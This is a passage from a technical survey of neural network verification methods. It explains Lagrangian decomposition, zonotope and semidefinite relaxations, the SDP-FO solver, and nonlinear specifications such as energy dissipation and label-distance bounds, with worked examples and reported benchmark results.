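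The difference can be large before convergence. For the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(y-3.5)$ on top of the two-ReLU network, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.5, and the best dual bound is 0.375. If the multiplier of the top neuron's affine equation is $-\tfrac18$ and the multipliers for the two neurons below it are $-\tfrac1{16}$, each lower ReLU has $a=\tfrac18$. With $\lambda=0$ for those ReLUs, one maximum in the 2018 dual is at $z=-2$ and the other is at $x=2$, which no ReLU could produce together. Each ReLU contributes $\tfrac38$, and the total bound is 0.875, worse than the interval bound. With the same multipliers, decomposition gets $\tfrac18$ from each ReLU and already reaches 0.375.

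### Two solvers and a test on CIFAR-10

The simpler solver works like the 2018 one, except that it moves each $\rho_l$ against the disagreement $z_l^B-z_l^A$. Bunel and colleagues call the method supergradient ascent because they compute lower bounds. Adam, a common training rule, sets the step sizes based on past gradients.

The second solver, the proximal method, adds a quadratic penalty on disagreement,

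$$-\sum_l\frac{1}{2\eta_l}\big\|z_l^B-z_l^A\big\|^2,$$

and after each round updates $\rho_l$ to $\rho_l-(z_l^B-z_l^A)/\eta_l$. The penalty makes the inner problem smoother, but it also couples neighbouring pieces, so the closed forms no longer solve it directly. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm gets round this. It replaces the objective with its linear approximation at the current point, maximizes that with the same corner formulas, and moves part of the way towards the answer. Along that line the true objective is a quadratic, so a formula gives the best step length. A supergradient method has no such formula and needs a step-size schedule. Whichever solver produced $\rho$, the certificate is the value of $Q(\rho)$.

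Both solvers can start from the multipliers of Wong and Kolter's single backward pass. Decomposition then begins with exactly their bound.

Bunel and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They trained the network on adversarial examples with perturbations of up to 8/255 and bounded its outputs under perturbations of up to 12/255. All methods received the same intermediate bounds. As a reference, they ran Gurobi, a commercial solver, to optimality on four CPUs. Every other method ran on one GPU. They set the numbers of iterations so that the competing dual methods took the same average time.

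In that time, supergradient ascent on the decomposition gave consistently tighter bounds than the 2018 dual, and the proximal method gave even tighter bounds on average. Inserting the 2018 dual's final $\mu$ into $Q$ also tightened most bounds, as expected from the theorem, but optimizing $Q$ from the start usually worked better. Stopping Gurobi early made its bounds much looser without a comparable reduction in runtime. The comparison with Gurobi reflects differences in both algorithm and hardware, which Bunel and colleagues acknowledge, though they count parallelism as part of their method's advantage. The comparison between the two duals is better controlled because both ran on the same GPU with the same update rule.

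A later test by another group supports the speed claim. In *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*, Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022) bounded every neuron in turn in a 5,196-neuron network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The proximal decomposition solver took 15 seconds on average, compared with 2,132 seconds for the linear program, and its bounds were only slightly worse.

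### A nonconvex route to the same optimum

*An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems* (Bunel, Hinder and colleagues, 2020), by a second group at DeepMind and Google, returns to the primal problem, the relaxation itself. It is motivated by the difficulty generic methods have with long chains of constraints. Simplex and interior-point solvers factorize linear systems, and dense layers make those systems dense. Methods with steps that take little computation avoid factorization but can need many steps. For example, suppose $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1, each later $x_i$ lies between $-1$ and $x_{i-1}$, and the aim is to maximize $x_n$. Starting from zero, standard methods of this kind need at least $n-1$ iterations before $x_1$ moves, because information travels one link per iteration.

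The reformulation removes the chain. In the triangle relaxation, a ReLU's output lies between the ReLU itself and the triangle's upper edge. Every such value is a mixture of the two:

$$x=(1-\theta)\max(0,z)+\theta\,\frac{\overline{z}}{\overline{z}-\underline{z}}(z-\underline{z}),\qquad 0\le\theta\le1.$$

The input and the $\theta$ values determine every neuron through a forward pass, so the only remaining constraints are that the input lies in $S$ and each $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. Projected gradient ascent, the method adversarial attacks use, handles both by projecting back onto the allowed set after each step. This search attacks the relaxation, and it reduces to an ordinary adversarial attack on the network when every $\theta$ is held at 0.

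In the two-ReLU network, raising either $\theta$ never lowers the output, so the output is largest when both equal 1. It is then $\tfrac12(z_1+2)+\tfrac12(z_2+2)=x_1+2$, and its maximum over the box is 3, which is the optimum of the linear program.

A proof still needs an upper bound. The backward pass provides one, because the gradients it computes also serve as Lagrange multipliers for a dual bound. Each iteration therefore gives both a lower and an upper bound on the relaxation's optimal value, and the user can stop when the gap between them is small enough. The 2018 dual in its original form has no such stopping rule.

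Multiplying $\theta$ by functions of earlier neurons makes the new problem nonconvex, so ascent might get stuck at a local optimum. The global optimum does not change, because the mixtures cover exactly the points that the relaxation allows. Bunel and colleagues prove that false local optima can occur only where the lower and upper limits on some value meet. Changing $\theta$ there changes the gradient but not the value, and with a bad $\theta$ the gradient can fail to show a direction of improvement. A good $\theta$ always exists, and a backward sweep from the last neuron to the first finds it with about as much computation as one gradient. A more elaborate version also escapes from the neighbourhood of such points and provably gets within $\epsilon$ of the optimum after a number of gradient computations proportional to $1/\epsilon^3$. For the simple method, the number is proportional to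 $1/\epsilon$ if the iterates stay away from these points.

These guarantees are limited for deep ReLU networks because they assume smooth functions, and the ReLU is not differentiable at zero. The constants can also grow exponentially with depth. For example, in a chain of $n$ steps that each double their input, the relevant constant is $4^n$. The main evidence for the method is therefore its measured performance.

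The tests used CIFAR-10 networks with 100, 8,308 and 46,912 hidden units, trained on adversarial examples, with ReLU or softplus activations (softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU). The reformulation had a limit of 50 iterations and needed 4 to 25 on average, depending on the network. The 2018 dual had a limit of 500. The reformulation was 3 to 50 times faster than the 2018 dual and always gave tighter bounds. On the largest ReLU network, it took 0.175 seconds per bound, against 1.1 seconds for the 2018 dual. General-purpose solvers were practical only on the smallest network, where the faster one took 13 seconds.

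On that smallest network, with ReLUs, the average bound was 17.0 from intervals, 13.7 from the 2018 dual and 5.68 from the reformulation. The last two methods solve problems with the same optimum, so their bounds differ only because the optimization was unfinished. Bunel and colleagues suspect that the kinks in the 2018 dual slow it down. Its multipliers are also unbounded and hard to initialize, whereas every $\theta$ can start at one half.

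On the largest ReLU network, the method was fast but its bounds were too loose to be useful. They averaged 1.5 million, compared with 1.6 million for the 2018 dual and 2.4 million for intervals, while a proof of robustness requires zero or less. The intermediate bounds came from interval arithmetic, and no solver can go below the optimum that they determine. On networks trained with IBP, interval bounds were already so close to the optimum that better optimization added little. The paper contains no timing comparison with Lagrangian decomposition, so it does not show which of the two 2020 methods is faster.

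### Replacing boxes with zonotopes

Both 2020 methods stop at the linear program's optimum. Jordan and colleagues went past it by changing the sets that confine the hidden values. Earlier dual methods used a box for each layer, with a separate interval for each neuron. A zonotope is a set of the form

$$\{\,e+Gy:\;-1\le y_j\le1\ \text{for every } j\,\},$$

with centre $e$ and a matrix $G$. Several neurons can depend on the same $y_j$, so a zonotope can record that two neurons are never large together.

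In the two-ReLU network, $z_1=x_1+x_2$ and $z_2=x_1-x_2$ fill a diamond, $|z_1|+|z_2|\le2$. The surrounding box also contains the point $(2,2)$, which no input produces. With $\rho=0$, maximizing $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ gives 4 over the box and 2, the true maximum, over the diamond. The best multipliers lower the bound over the box only to 3.

Over a box, each piece of the decomposition splits into one problem per neuron, but over a zonotope it becomes the problem of verifying a two-layer network, which is NP-hard in general. Jordan and colleagues therefore divide each layer's neurons into groups and keep only the dependencies within a group. With one neuron per group, the zonotope reduces to a box. For a pair of neurons, the zonotope is a polygon, and the maximum lies at a vertex, a point where the boundary crosses an axis, or the origin. If $G$ has $m$ columns, listing these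 candidates takes time proportional to $m\log m$.

The ZonoDual algorithm optimizes $\rho$ with groups of two, then uses mixed-integer programming to evaluate the bound once more with larger groups. For any fixed $\rho$, its bound is at least as tight as the decomposition bound over the surrounding boxes. For layers after the first, the zonotopes are approximations, so some dependencies are still lost.

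The share of MNIST images that each method verified, with its running time, shows how much the gain depends on the network:

| Network | $\epsilon$ | Decomposition with boxes | ZonoDual |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected, 5×100 | 0.026 | 19.8% (7 s) | 28.5% (24 s) |
| fully connected, 8×100 | 0.026 | 19.1% (15 s) | 21.8% (19 s) |
| fully connected, 5×200 | 0.015 | 33.2% (8 s) | 41.8% (28 s) |
| fully connected, 8×200 | 0.015 | 27.4% (17 s) | 29.7% (26 s) |
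| small convolutional | 0.12 | 16.6% (6 s) | 52.6% (38 s) |

The improvement is large for the convolutional network and small for the deeper fully connected ones. PRIMA, a verifier that bounds groups of neurons jointly by other means, proved more in every row. It reached 51.0% on the first network and 59.8% on the last, but took 159 seconds on the first. β-CROWN, which combines case splitting with bounds that take very little compute, reached 72.7% on the convolutional network in 7 seconds. ZonoDual ran without splitting in this test. Jordan and colleagues doubt that adding splitting would let it overtake β-CROWN, because splitting can require bounds for millions of subproblems.

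## The semidefinite relaxation and its memory-efficient solver

The zonotopes of Jordan and colleagues represent dependencies between neurons only within small groups, whereas a semidefinite relaxation has a variable for the product of every pair of neurons in the network. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced the version that DeepMind's solver uses. On the two-ReLU network, whose true maximum is 2, this relaxation gives an upper bound of $1+\sqrt2$, about 2.41, compared with 3 from the linear program.

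### A ReLU written with products

Let $x=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Three conditions describe this relation exactly:

$$x\ge 0,\qquad x\ge z,\qquad x(x-z)\le 0.$$

The first two make both factors of the product non-negative, so the product can be at most zero only if one factor is zero. Hence $x$ equals 0 or $z$, and since it is at least as large as both, it is the larger of the two. Unlike the triangle, this description needs no intermediate bounds. Limits on a neuron's value can also take this form, because $l\le x\le u$ holds exactly when $(x-l)(x-u)\le0$, or

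$$x^2\le(l+u)\,x-lu.$$

Verification is now a problem with a linear objective and quadratic constraints. It is as hard as before, because products of variables are not convex.

### Replacing products with new variables

Let $v$ be the vector containing 1, all the inputs and all the hidden activations, and let $P=vv^\top$ be the matrix of all pairwise products of its entries. The first row of $P$ contains the values in $v$, because each is multiplied by 1. Every constraint above is linear in the entries of $P$. For example, $x(x-z)\le0$ bounds the entry for $x^2$ by a weighted sum of the entries for products of $x$ with neurons in the layer below.

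The only remaining difficulty is the requirement that $P$ be a table of products, $P=vv^\top$ for some $v$. Raghunathan and colleagues instead require only that the top-left entry be 1 and that $P$ be positive semidefinite, meaning that $a^\top Pa\ge0$ for every vector $a$. Every product table is positive semidefinite because $a^\top vv^\top a=(a^\top v)^2\ge0$. Other matrices also meet the weaker requirement, so the new problem is a relaxation. It is convex, and because it maximizes a linear function over positive semidefinite matrices under linear constraints, it is a semidefinite program (SDP).

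The entry for $x^2$ therefore can't be smaller than the square of the entry for $x$, but it can be larger, which accounts for much of the relaxation's looseness.

A geometric picture makes the effect easier to calculate. Positive semidefinite matrices are exactly the tables of dot products between vectors. Each neuron therefore becomes a vector $\vec x$, the number 1 becomes a unit vector $\vec e$, and the neuron's value is $\vec x\cdot\vec e$, its component along $\vec e$. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that $\vec x\cdot(\vec x-\vec z)=0$ puts the ReLU's output on a sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to $\vec z$. The farthest that such a sphere reaches along $\vec e$ is

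$$\tfrac12\big(\vec z\cdot\vec e+\|\vec z\|\big).$$

If $\vec z$ points along $\vec e$, this equals the true ReLU value. As $\vec z$ leans further from $\vec e$, it gets longer for the same value, and the relaxation overestimates the output more.

Limits on hidden neurons help because they restrict these lengths. The SDP has a finite bound even with limits on the inputs alone, but when Raghunathan and colleagues dropped the quadratic limits on hidden layers, it failed to certify more than 90% of test images.

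### Where 2.41 comes from

In the two-ReLU network, the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between $-1$ and 1, so their vectors have length at most 1. Write $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the outputs of the ReLUs, with inputs $z_1=x_1+x_2$ and $z_2=x_1-x_2$. Adding the two largest possible outputs gives

$$y_1+y_2\le \vec x_1\cdot\vec e+\tfrac12\big(\|\vec x_1+\vec x_2\|+\|\vec x_1-\vec x_2\|\big).$$

The two lengths on the right are the diagonals of a parallelogram with sides $\vec x_1$ and $\vec x_2$. The squares of the diagonals add up to $2\|\vec x_1\|^2+2\|\vec x_2\|^2$, which is at most 4, so the lengths add up to at most $2\sqrt2$ and the bound is $1+\sqrt2$. The SDP reaches this bound when $\vec x_1=\vec e$ and $\vec x_2$ is a unit vector orthogonal to $\vec e$.

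The linear program reached 3 by letting both ReLUs return 1.5 when their inputs equal 1. In the SDP, one ReLU can still do this, but only if $\|\vec x_1+\vec x_2\|=2$, which forces $\vec x_1=\vec x_2$. Then $\vec x_1-\vec x_2$ is zero, so the other ReLU must return 0. The triangle constraints allow both ReLUs to return 1.5 together because each constraint depends only on its own neuron's input.

The remaining gap of 0.41 arises because the relaxation enforces the ReLU constraint only on average. Each entry of the optimal matrix is the average of a product of two variables over two equally likely cases. In both cases $x_1=1$, while $x_2$ is $1$ in one and $-1$ in the other. The ReLU inputs are 2 and 0 in the first case and 0 and 2 in the second. The output is 1.71 where the input is 2, and 0.71 where the input is 0. Neither is a correct ReLU output, but $y(y-z)$ is $-0.5$ for one and $0.5$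 for the other, so it averages to zero.

The SDP is looser than the triangle relaxation in some respects. For a single ReLU whose input is bounded between $-1$ and 3 and equals 1, the triangle allows an output of up to 1.5, while the SDP allows up to $\tfrac12(1+\sqrt5)$, about 1.62. Later SDP verifiers therefore add the triangle's upper edge as a constraint. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) also includes constraints formed by multiplying pairs of valid linear inequalities.

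The advantage of joint constraints can grow with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues consider one hidden layer of $m$ ReLUs with $d$ inputs between $-1$ and 1, random weights of $+1$ or $-1$, and the sum of the ReLUs as the objective. At the zero input, the triangle constraints allow every ReLU to output $d/2$, half its upper limit, so the linear program's bound is at least $md/2$. In the SDP, no output vector is longer than its input vector, and a random weight matrix stretches vectors by a factor of at most about $\sqrt m+\sqrt d$, so with high probability the bound is at most a constant times $m\sqrt d+d\sqrt m$. When $m=d$, the linear program's bound grows like $d^2$, compared with $d^{1.5}$ for the SDP.

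### Why standard solvers fail at scale

Raghunathan and colleagues solved their SDPs with MOSEK, a commercial interior-point solver. An interior-point method moves through the inside of the allowed set and solves a large linear system at each step. The SDP took around 25 minutes per MNIST image on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program. Their networks had at most 500 hidden neurons.

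Dathathri and colleagues put the memory requirement of these methods at $O(n^4)$ and the running time at $O(n^6)$ for $n$ activations. The main obstacle to storage is the linear system, which relates the entries of $P$ to one another. With 10,000 activations, $P$ has about 50 million distinct entries and fits easily in an ordinary computer's memory, but the system's own matrix would have more than $10^{15}$ distinct entries and take up about 10 petabytes at eight bytes each. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2022) reports that even a classifier with a single layer of 200 ReLUs on MNIST is close to MOSEK's limit, because the 784 pixels also take up rows and columns of $P$.

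Depth causes a separate numerical problem. Interior-point methods rely on strict feasibility, which means that some allowed matrix must have only positive eigenvalues. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that stays on the same line.) Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, tested this condition on small networks with 20 neurons per layer and images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels. They computed how large the smallest eigenvalue of an allowed matrix can be. On MNIST, the average fell from about $2\times10^{-5}$ with two layers to $3.5\times10^{-9}$ with eight, and was indistinguishable from zero with ten. Even with 512-bit numbers, their solver completed this computation for only 18% of cases at ten layers and none at sixteen.

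Ueda and colleagues suspect that this problem, and not only computing time, has held back SDP verification. They also warn that it can be worse for first-order methods, which use slopes but not curvature. Dathathri and colleagues' solver, SDP-FO, is a first-order method. Poor conditioning can slow it but cannot invalidate its bound, because the bound holds for every allowed choice of multipliers.

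### A quadratic Lagrangian

SDP-FO works entirely with multipliers and never stores $P$. It attaches a non-negative multiplier to each constraint. Write $z_l=W_lx_l+b_l$ as before, and let $\odot$ multiply two vectors entry by entry. The Lagrangian is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal L(x,\lambda)=F(x)+\sum_l\Big[&\lambda_l^{a\top}x_{l+1}+\lambda_l^{b\top}(x_{l+1}-z_l)-\lambda_l^{c\top}\big(x_{l+1}\odot(x_{l+1}-z_l)\big)\\&-\lambda_l^{d\top}\big((x_l-\underline x_l)\odot(x_l-\overline x_l)\big)\Big].\end{aligned}$$

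A point that satisfies all the constraints makes every added term non-negative, so the maximum of $\mathcal L$ is an upper bound on the true maximum. The multipliers must be non-negative because the constraints are inequalities. (The paper prints the penalty terms with the opposite sign, which would suit a minimization.)

The two-ReLU network again shows how the multipliers work. Put a multiplier $\gamma$ on each product constraint and set the others to zero:

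$$\mathcal L=y_1+y_2-\gamma\,y_1(y_1-z_1)-\gamma\,y_2(y_2-z_2).$$

For fixed inputs, the best $y_k$ is $\tfrac{1}{2\gamma}+\tfrac12z_k$. Substituting it leaves $\tfrac1{2\gamma}+x_1+\tfrac\gamma2(x_1^2+x_2^2)$, which over the input box is at most

$$1+\gamma+\frac1{2\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=\tfrac12$ the bound is 2.5, below the linear program's 3. At $\gamma=1/\sqrt2$ it is $1+\sqrt2$, the optimum of the SDP. The 2018 dual bound penalizes each unit of violation of an equation by a fixed amount. The product constraint makes the penalty also depend on the neuron's value, which brings the bound below 3.

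A large network has no such short calculation. The 2018 dual split into one small problem per variable, but here the products tie neurons in adjacent layers together. After rescaling every activation to lie between $-1$ and 1, the Lagrangian has the form

$$\mathcal L(x,\lambda)=c(\lambda)+g(\lambda)^\top x+\tfrac12x^\top H(\lambda)x,$$

where $c$, $g$ and $H$ depend linearly on $\lambda$, apart from constants. Maximizing a general quadratic function over a box is NP-hard, so SDP-FO bounds this maximum too.

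### Repairing any choice of multipliers

Each rescaled activation satisfies $x_i^2\le1$. The constraint is redundant, since the limits are already in the problem, but Dathathri and colleagues add it again with its own multiplier $\kappa_i\ge0$. Let $w=(1,x)$, with one further multiplier $\kappa_0$ for the leading 1, and collect the linear and quadratic terms in one matrix:

$$M(\lambda)=\begin{pmatrix}0&g(\lambda)^\top\\ g(\lambda)&H(\lambda)\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\mathrm{diag}(\kappa)-M(\lambda).$$

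The squares of the entries of $w$ are at most 1, so

$$\mathcal L(x,\lambda)\le c(\lambda)+\tfrac12\sum_i\kappa_i-\tfrac12w^\top Aw.$$

If $A$ is positive semidefinite, the last term cannot raise the bound, so we may drop it. The usual way to enforce this condition is to project onto the set of positive semidefinite matrices after each step, which requires a full eigendecomposition. SDP-FO instead corrects the multipliers $\kappa_i$. If the smallest eigenvalue of $A$ is $-0.2$, adding 0.2 to every $\kappa_i$ raises all the eigenvalues by 0.2 and makes $A$ positive semidefinite. With $N$ activations, this correction adds $0.1(N+1)$ to the bound.

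Built into the objective, the repair gives the function that SDP-FO minimizes over all $\lambda\ge0$ and $\kappa\ge0$:

$$f(\lambda,\kappa)=c(\lambda)+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1^\top\Big[\kappa-\min\big(0,\operatorname{mineig}(\mathrm{diag}(\kappa)-M(\lambda))\big)\mathbf 1\Big]_+.$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones and mineig is the smallest eigenvalue. For non-negative $\kappa$ the bracket is never negative, so $f$ is $c$ plus half the sum of the repaired $\kappa$. Every non-negative choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, though the bound may be loose.

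For the two-ReLU network at $\gamma=\tfrac12$, the vector $\kappa$ has five entries, for the constant, the two inputs and the two rescaled outputs. Three choices show the size of the repair:

| $\kappa$ | smallest eigenvalue of $A$ | cost of repair | bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0)$ | $-1.12$ | 2.81 | 3.81 |
| $(1,\,1,\,0.5,\,0,\,0)$ | $-0.22$ | 0.56 | 2.81 |
| $(1,\,1.5,\,0.5,\,0,\,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

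The last row matches the bound from the hand calculation. Minimizing over all the multipliers gives the same value as the SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues, provided both use the same quadratic constraints. Dathathri and colleagues prove this with strong duality, so the bound is looser than the SDP's only if the minimization stops early.

Dathathri and colleagues trace the eigenvalue form to general work on semidefinite programming by Helmberg and Rendl and by Nesterov. An earlier verification paper, *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), also uses this form, for networks with one hidden layer. It bounds how fast the output can change by letting each activation's slope take any value between 0 and 1. The resulting problem resembles MAXCUT, the task of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many connections as possible between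 them. Goemans and Williamson had found a well-known semidefinite relaxation of MAXCUT in 1995. The dual of the 2018 paper's relaxation also contains a largest-eigenvalue term, so any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. The SDP depends on the weights but not on the image, which made the bound practical to minimize during training. The construction does not extend directly to deeper networks.

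### One eigenvector per step

SDP-FO uses a subgradient of $f$ to improve the multipliers. Only the eigenvalue term is awkward to differentiate, and it requires just one eigenvector. Let $v$ be a unit eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of $A$. Replacing that eigenvalue in $f$ with $v^\top Av$, which equals it, and differentiating with $v$ held fixed gives a valid subgradient.

When the eigenvalue is negative, we can interpret a descent step much as in the 2018 dual. Let $w=\sqrt{N+1}\,v$ be the scaled eigenvector. The slope of $f$ with respect to $\kappa_i$ is $\tfrac12(1-w_i^2)$, so a descent step raises $\kappa_i$ wherever $w_i$ lies outside $[-1,1]$. If the first entry of $w$ is 1, the other entries are candidate activations, and the step raises the multipliers of the constraints they violate. Any multiplier that falls below zero is then set to zero.

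The solver finds $v$ with the Lanczos algorithm, which starts from some vector, multiplies it repeatedly by $A$, and picks the best approximate eigenvector among all combinations of the results. It never needs $A$ itself, only products of $A$ with a vector. For a vector with leading entry $v_0$ and remaining entries $v_{1:N}$, the product is

$$Av=\kappa\odot v-\begin{pmatrix}g^\top v_{1:N}\\ g\,v_0+Hv_{1:N}\end{pmatrix}.$$

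The vector $g$ is the gradient of the Lagrangian at $x=0$, and $Hv_{1:N}$ is the derivative of that gradient in the direction $v_{1:N}$. Automatic differentiation, which also computes gradients during training, computes both. The Lagrangian consists of entry-by-entry operations and forward passes through single layers, so the product with $H$ takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass. The solver doesn't need to convert convolutions into explicit matrices, and its core is about 100 lines of code.

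The search starts at $\lambda=0$, where $H=0$ for a linear specification and the best $\kappa$ is $\kappa_i=|g_i|$ for each activation and $\kappa_0=\sum_i|g_i|$. The starting bound is therefore the one that the intermediate bounds give on their own, which is 4 in the two-ReLU example.

Dathathri and colleagues found that different multipliers needed very different step sizes. On one fully connected network, the gradients for the multipliers of the product constraints were around 1,000, while the final values of these multipliers were around 0.01. Stable optimization required adaptive step sizes, from Adam or the similar RMSProp. For the fully connected networks, they also divided the learning rate of these multipliers by ten.

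The redundant multipliers $\kappa_1,\dots,\kappa_N$ mainly help early in the search. An optimal solution always exists with all of them at zero, but without them any positive eigenvalue of $M$ adds a penalty proportional to $N+1$, which raises the bound sharply. The team sometimes penalized the multipliers or fixed them at zero midway through the run, and this occasionally improved the final bound.

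### The final check and the running time

A bound based on Lanczos is not yet a proof, because Lanczos only approximates the smallest eigenvalue of $A$. For any unit vector $v$, the value $v^\top Av$ is at least that eigenvalue, so an approximate eigenvector understates the required repair and can make the bound too low. The error in the eigenvalue is multiplied by $(N+1)/2$, so with 10,000 activations, an error of 0.0001 shifts the bound by about 0.5.

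For this reason, Dathathri and colleagues compute every reported bound with a full eigendecomposition. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 classifier, the Lanczos bounds differed from the exact ones by 0.14 on average. This error was modest compared with the average gap of 0.60 between the verified bounds and the attack results, but it was large enough to produce some false certificates.

On a large convolutional network, each solver step with Lanczos takes about 0.2 seconds, while a full eigendecomposition takes about 5 minutes. Running the full decomposition at each of 60,000 steps would take about 200 days, so the team runs it only for the final certificate. It took two hours on an image-generating network, and may be infeasible even once on still larger networks. For those, Dathathri and colleagues suggest error bounds for Lanczos that hold with high confidence, though the resulting certificate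 would no longer be an unconditional proof.

With $k$ Lanczos iterations per step, the search stores on the order of $Nk$ numbers, and $k$ can be far smaller than $N$; the team used 200 in its timing comparison. For fixed $k$, memory grows linearly with the number of activations, compared with the fourth power for interior-point methods. The final eigendecomposition needs more memory than the search because a standard routine needs the whole matrix.

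No comparable guarantee limits the number of steps. Subgradient methods with suitably shrinking step sizes converge to the optimum of a convex problem, but in the worst case, ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many steps. Dathathri and colleagues allowed 15,000 steps for fully connected networks, 60,000 for convolutional networks on MNIST and 150,000 for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. On one GPU, the longest runs took about 15 minutes for the fully connected networks and 3 hours for the convolutional ones, though most runs finished sooner.

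Dathathri and colleagues compared SDP-FO with MOSEK on the same relaxation, using a small network and ten MNIST images. SDP-FO's bounds were 0.10 higher on average, while MOSEK's bounds were 0.80 above the values that attacks reached. Most of the looseness therefore came from the relaxation rather than the solver, unless the attacks were weak. For convolutional networks, MOSEK cannot provide the reference value, and SDP-FO's bounds become looser as the networks grow. Dathathri and colleagues conclude that scaling further needs a better formulation or a better optimizer, but do not say which matters more.

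### Other ways to shrink the problem

Later researchers have tried to reduce the size of the SDP itself. Chiu and Zhang replace the large matrix with $UU^\top$, where $U$ has one row per activation and, in their experiments, at most ten columns. This product is always positive semidefinite and has far fewer unknowns. The problem is no longer convex, so the solution found does not prove a bound. Multipliers and a smallest-eigenvalue term again provide the proof, which is valid even if the search stops at a poor solution.

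The constraints also leave much of $P$ unused, because they involve only products within a layer or between adjacent layers. Boyer and colleagues use a known decomposition into one smaller matrix per pair of adjacent layers, which requires neighbouring matrices to have the same entries for the layer they share. For the deepest network of Raghunathan and colleagues, with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, three matrices with 985, 301 and 151 rows replace a single matrix with 1,135. The saving is limited because most of the rows come from the input layer.

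Boyer and colleagues reduce computation mainly by solving one SDP per image instead of one per wrong label. For a classifier with 1,000 labels, this replaces 999 SDPs per image with one. They add a variable for each wrong label that is 1 if the label is the attacker's best target and 0 otherwise, and the optimization then determines the target. They report that SDP relaxations still become looser as networks get deeper.

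Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, judge SDP solvers impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons, even with hardware acceleration. Dathathri and colleagues had run SDP-FO on networks with roughly 20,000 activations, but with the long running times given above. SDP-CROWN replaces the full SDP with a small one, which it uses to derive better linear bounds for a layer, adding a single parameter per layer. It then passes these bounds through the network by standard bound propagation.

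The gain appears when the permitted inputs form a ball, meaning the sum of squared changes is limited. Suppose 100 ReLUs receive inputs $x_i$ whose squares add up to at most 1, and we want the largest possible sum of their outputs. Triangle relaxations over the surrounding box give an upper bound of $\tfrac12\sum_ix_i+50$, which can reach 55 because the inputs can add up to 10. The bound of Chiu and colleagues replaces 50 with 5 and gives 10, the exact answer. In general, it can improve on bounds that treat each neuron separately by a factor as large as the square root of the number of neurons. Chiu and colleagues applied the method to a network with 65,000 neurons, averaging 73 seconds per image.

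## Specifications that are not linear in the network's output

A specification that is linear in the network's output can require "cat" to score higher than "truck", but it cannot directly limit the total probability that a classifier gives to vehicles. Qin and colleagues also point out that predictions usually feed into a larger system, where some errors matter more than others. In a self-driving car, it is acceptable for the vision system to mistake a dog for a cat, but not a tree for another car. They worked out three specifications that are not linear in the output.

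### Energy, label distances and sums

The first concerns a network that predicts how a pendulum moves. Its input is the current state: the horizontal position $w$, the height $h$ and the angular velocity $\omega$. Its output is the state $(w',h',\omega')$ one time step later. A pendulum of mass $m$ and length $r$ has energy

$$E(h,\omega)=mgh+\tfrac12mr^2\omega^2,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The specification is $E(h',\omega')\le E(h,\omega)$. Qin and colleagues call this conservation of energy, and Albarghouthi repeats the name in his textbook, but the property is dissipation. The pendulum is damped, so its energy may fall but must never rise.

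*Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026), which tests networks on projectiles, pendulums and springs, shows that a network can approximate an object's motion and still violate conservation of energy. A model can also satisfy the inequality while making inaccurate predictions, for example by always predicting that a pendulum hangs at rest.

If the inequality held for every state, no chain of predictions of any length could gain energy. Qin and colleagues prove it only for small boxes around test states, which doesn't rule out such a gain, because a later prediction may land outside the boxes. A frictionless system would also need a limit on energy loss. *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?* (Wang, 2026) derives certificates for such systems that bound the number of steps for which a model provably keeps a physical quantity, such as energy, at its initial level. Wang applies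 the known physical formula to the model's decoded state, because a model can conserve a learned quantity while its true energy drifts.

The second specification concerns the meaning of labels. Let $d_j$ be the distance between label $j$ and the true label $i$, with $d_i=0$, and let $P(j|x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to label $j$. The expected distance must stay below a threshold:

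$$\sum_j d_j\,P(j|x)\le\epsilon.$$

(Here $\epsilon$ is this threshold, not the size of a perturbation.) Qin and colleagues took the distances between the ten CIFAR-10 labels from WordNet, a database of word meanings. A cat is 0.13 from a dog and 0.28 from a truck. Their threshold of 0.23 allows a classifier to be certain that a cat is a dog, but not that it is a truck. The threshold separates all the animals from all the vehicles.

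The third comes from an accounting system that reads handwritten digits and adds them up. For $N$ images $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with true digits $i_1,\dots,i_N$, the expected error of the sum must stay small:

$$\sum_{j_1,\dots,j_N}\Big|\sum_{n=1}^N(j_n-i_n)\Big|\prod_{n=1}^NP(j_n|x_n)\le\epsilon.$$

Reading 3 and 5 as 4 and 4 does no harm here, although both labels are wrong.

### Convex-relaxable specifications

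Exact solvers handle these formulas poorly. Albarghouthi explains that solvers are mostly limited to linear arithmetic because the best known algorithms for polynomial inequalities take doubly exponential time in the worst case, and because adding exponentials makes the problem undecidable. Qin and colleagues therefore relax the specification as well as the network.

Write $y$ for the network's output $x_L$, and let $S_{\text{out}}$ be the box that the intermediate bounds give for it. The graph of $F$ is the set of all triples $(x_0,y,t)$ with $t=F(x_0,y)$, $x_0\in S$ and $y\in S_{\text{out}}$. A specification is convex-relaxable if an efficient procedure can produce a bounded, closed convex set $C$ that contains this graph. Verification then becomes one optimization problem:

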